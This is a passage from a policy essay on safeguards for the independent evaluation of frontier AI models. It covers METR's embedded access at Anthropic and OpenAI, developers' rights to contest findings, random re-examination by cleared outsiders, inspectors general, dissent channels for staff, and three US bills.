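METR could also compare the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers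 more. The public wording was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out that it made the speed-up seem further from the threshold than the private figures supported.

Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. This is some evidence that METR will publish findings a company dislikes, although Anthropic chose to allow the review.

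### Publication rights at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic changed its terms in October 2026, when it announced that six METR employees would work at the company with access similar to that of its own staff. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes (2026) adds in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The company also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

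OpenAI followed in November, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each examine an agreed part of its work and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. How much this differs from Anthropic's terms depends on what counts as confidential. A company could call nearly everything inside its offices confidential, whereas a short list of sensitive subjects would be harder to interpret so broadly.

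Critics doubt that such assessors are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because it has too few people and Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that some of those employees also use. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

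METR's published criticism partly answers this, since friendship has not kept it from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR also took no payment for the research assessment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. But neither fact addresses the point about revocation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) made a similar objection in a letter to Senate leaders, co-signed by many other organisations. The signatories argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory independent audits. In December the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

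All these agreements let outsiders check companies but not governments. METR can compare what Anthropic says publicly with what it writes privately, but it has no right to do the same for the NSA's benchmark or CAISI's unpublished reports.

### The developer's right to see and contest a finding

Evaluators make mistakes that the developer is well placed to spot, such as a wrong setting or a badly built task. Under a right to contest, the evaluator would send the developer a draft with the supporting evidence, and the developer would have a fixed time to reply. Someone who had not run the original test would settle any dispute, and the evaluator would publish the developer's reply. For a classified test, the developer would need staff with security clearances.

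Several evaluators have some of these safeguards. CAISI's agreements provide for sharing results, and Anthropic studied the records of the British institute's July incident and published its own account. The order provides no appeal against the NSA's designations. An Ankang detainee could ask for a second assessment, but only from the authorities that had arranged the first.

A drawback of the right to challenge findings is that developers contest only the adverse ones, so every successful challenge moves a model towards "safe". The earlier example had 240 adverse findings, of which 160 were correct and 80 wrong, and 760 clean ones, of which 40 were wrong. Suppose challenges overturn three-quarters of the wrong adverse findings and also, through pressure or clever argument, a tenth of the correct ones.

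| | Before challenges | After challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings that stand | 240 | 164 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 67% | 88% |
| Clean reports | 760 | 836 |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 5.3% | 6.7% |

On these invented figures, the trade-off looks worthwhile because adverse findings become much more reliable and clean reports become only slightly less reliable. It would look worse if large companies could wear evaluators down. If challenges overturned half of the correct adverse findings, a cleared model would have about a 13% chance of being dangerous.

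### Security-cleared outside re-examiners

Wang Wanxing's hospital diagnosis came into serious doubt only when two specialists from outside the Chinese police examined him. An equivalent for AI would be a team with security clearance, but from outside the host agency, that retests some of the same models and publishes whether it agrees with the original results.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, leaving nobody with the right expertise in a position to catch errors. She suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict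 outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for income. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

Liu's proposal deals well with commercial pressure and technical mistakes, but less well with a host agency that wants to suppress a finding, since the centres she names work under contract to the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA. The Energy Department's laboratories, which have long handled nuclear secrets, would be further from the NSA's budget. Either way, re-examiners would need permission to publish at least whether they agree with the finding.

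A re-examining team does not need to repeat every test to expose suppressed findings. Suppose it picks one model in five at random and detects 80% of real dangers. If the host has suppressed a true adverse finding about a model, the team has a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) of picking that model and finding the danger, and an 84% chance of missing it. If the host has suppressed ten such findings, the chance that all ten stay hidden is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%, so the team has about an 83% chance of exposing at least one.

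| Share of models re-examined | One finding suppressed | Five suppressed | Ten suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 8% | 34% | 57% |
| One in five | 16% | 58% | 83% |
| One in two | 40% | 92% | over 99% |

Each figure is the chance of exposing at least one suppressed finding. Random checks work well against a host that habitually suppresses findings, but are poor at catching one that does it once, for a favoured company. Since only a few developers make frontier models, re-examining every important model might be simpler.

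The calculation assumes that someone other than the host chooses the models at random. A host that chose them could steer the team away from all ten suppressed findings. It also assumes that the team is free to publish and has the same access as the first evaluator, including the same version of the model and the same freedom to switch off its safeguards. If the host could block half of the team's disclosures, the 83% would fall to 57%. Finally, it assumes that all ten findings were correct. If only two-thirds were, as in the earlier example, the figure would be about 68%.

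No AI evaluator has its work routinely re-examined by cleared outsiders. The British institute's plan for METR to review the July incident comes closest, but it covers a single event that the institute had already made public. Routine re-examination would be expensive, since the outside team would need its own computers and experts, and each additional person with access could leak information.

### Inspectors general and reports to legislators

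An inspector general investigates a government agency from within and reports to legislators as well as to the agency's head. Inspectors general can read classified files and interview staff, so they could discover that a manager had rewritten a finding. The NSA and the Commerce Department each have one, but no public evidence shows that either inspector general has examined how the government tests AI models.

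Review by inspectors general suits secret work because the evidence can stay inside the agency. But it is slow, usually starts after the harm has occurred, and depends on presidents not interfering with the inspectors. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's.

Legislators can act on information they aren't allowed to make public. In 2013, the British parliamentary committee that oversees GCHQ objected that Huawei employed the engineers who tested its equipment, and the government responded with an oversight board and a yearly audit. Congress had less information in June 2026, when it apparently learned from newspapers that CAISI had stopped publishing.

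A required yearly report would prevent such surprises. It could give the numbers of models tested, adverse findings, withheld findings and designations, and the average time between finding a flaw and telling the software's maker. None of these numbers would help an attacker much. A legislator could use them to see whether an evaluator had stopped finding problems or only stopped reporting them.

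### Protected channels for dissenting staff

All the safeguards so far rely on someone outside the team noticing a problem, but the people who ran the test usually know about it first. In 2004 Don Johnson knew that the NSA had rejected a safer way of generating one of Dual EC's two points, but the agency had told him not to discuss it publicly. A protected channel would let such a person take an objection to an inspector general, a legislator or a cleared review panel without losing their job or clearance.

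On a smaller scale, an evaluator could let any team member attach a written dissent to a report and publish the number of dissents, even if their contents stayed secret. METR did something similar in November. According to Brinsa, it said that most of the staff who had worked on the assessment had concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, so readers could tell that the team was not unanimous. Neither the NSA nor CAISI has published a dissent from an AI assessment.

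American intelligence staff have some legal routes for complaining to inspectors general and congressional committees. These routes protect secrets well, but the public may never learn that anyone complained. Dissent also takes up managers' time, and some of it will be mistaken or personal. Legislators have started to consider stronger protection for people who work on AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the provisions of a wide-ranging draft bill that House members released in June.

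### Three bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act was also the basis for one of three bills that would turn some of these safeguards into law. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the 269-page draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", a private auditor certified by CAISI. The Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that on 23 July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports.

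Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act as a way to set uniform national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, as Targeted News Service recorded. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" and said the law should require them everywhere. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. None of the three bills has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

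| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host agency of the regulator | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Who examines the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal requirements | No binding safety standards | Approval before release | Government-set safety standards |
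| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators the deepest access. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would cover the months when a developer may already be relying on a model that no outsider has seen. But the same department would employ the evaluators and decide whether to block a model, a combination Liu criticised at the NSA. Under the other two bills, an outside organisation would hold its own copy of an adverse finding, making it harder for the department to suppress. However, if those bills follow the June draft and let developers hire their own auditors, auditors who want to be rehired will have a reason to be lenient.

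All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which promotes the industry. The June draft would also have the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director. Under American law, an official who appoints someone can usually dismiss them unless Congress provides otherwise. The White House removed Collin Burns from the same post after four days. A fixed term would give the director some protection.

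The publication duties that sponsors have described fall mainly on companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the three members promise incident reporting and more transparency from the leading developers. Such duties would have given the public more information about American models this year, but they would not have stopped the administration from silencing CAISI. To prevent that, Congress would have to require the evaluator itself to publish its findings by a set date.

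A company that could lose a product needs a way to appeal. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process", but their announcement does not name anyone who would hear an appeal. If the Commerce Department heard it, it would be judging its own decision. American courts can normally review an agency's final decisions, but a judge could do little without seeing the evidence, including any classified part.

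The timing of the SAFE AI Act creates another difficulty. Hashim and colleagues note that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. For more than a year, the secretary could halt a model before the bill's system of standards and evaluators was working, and companies would have good reason to ask what evidence supported the order.

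### Lending secret knowledge to a civilian regulator

Supporters of the NSA's role can object that a regulator in the Commerce Department would lack the secret knowledge that some tests require. Without it, a tester might judge a model dangerous when it added nothing to what enemies could already do, or harmless when it had found a way into a system the tester did not know about.

The usual reply is that the government can lend the regulator people who have this knowledge, as CAISI's agreements already allow. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies pool their expertise to set hazard levels for AI and publish them within six months. People can hold a security clearance without working for an intelligence agency, as the British Huawei centre's engineers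 and auditors did.

An NSA specialist lent to a civilian regulator for a year before returning still needs the NSA's approval for the next promotion, so the problem of dual loyalty remains. Longer postings would help, and so would having the regulator's civilian director write the specialist's appraisal. The regulator would also need specialists from more than one agency, and permanent staff able to follow their reasoning. Experts with security clearances are scarce, so each loan would leave the lending agency short of expertise.

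The NSA would probably refuse to share some secrets with the regulator. The regulator could then state in its finding that the agency had declined to answer a question that mattered to the result. After the Dual EC affair, Ronald Rivest similarly suggested that NIST should treat the NSA's silence about a standard as a reason to start replacing that standard.
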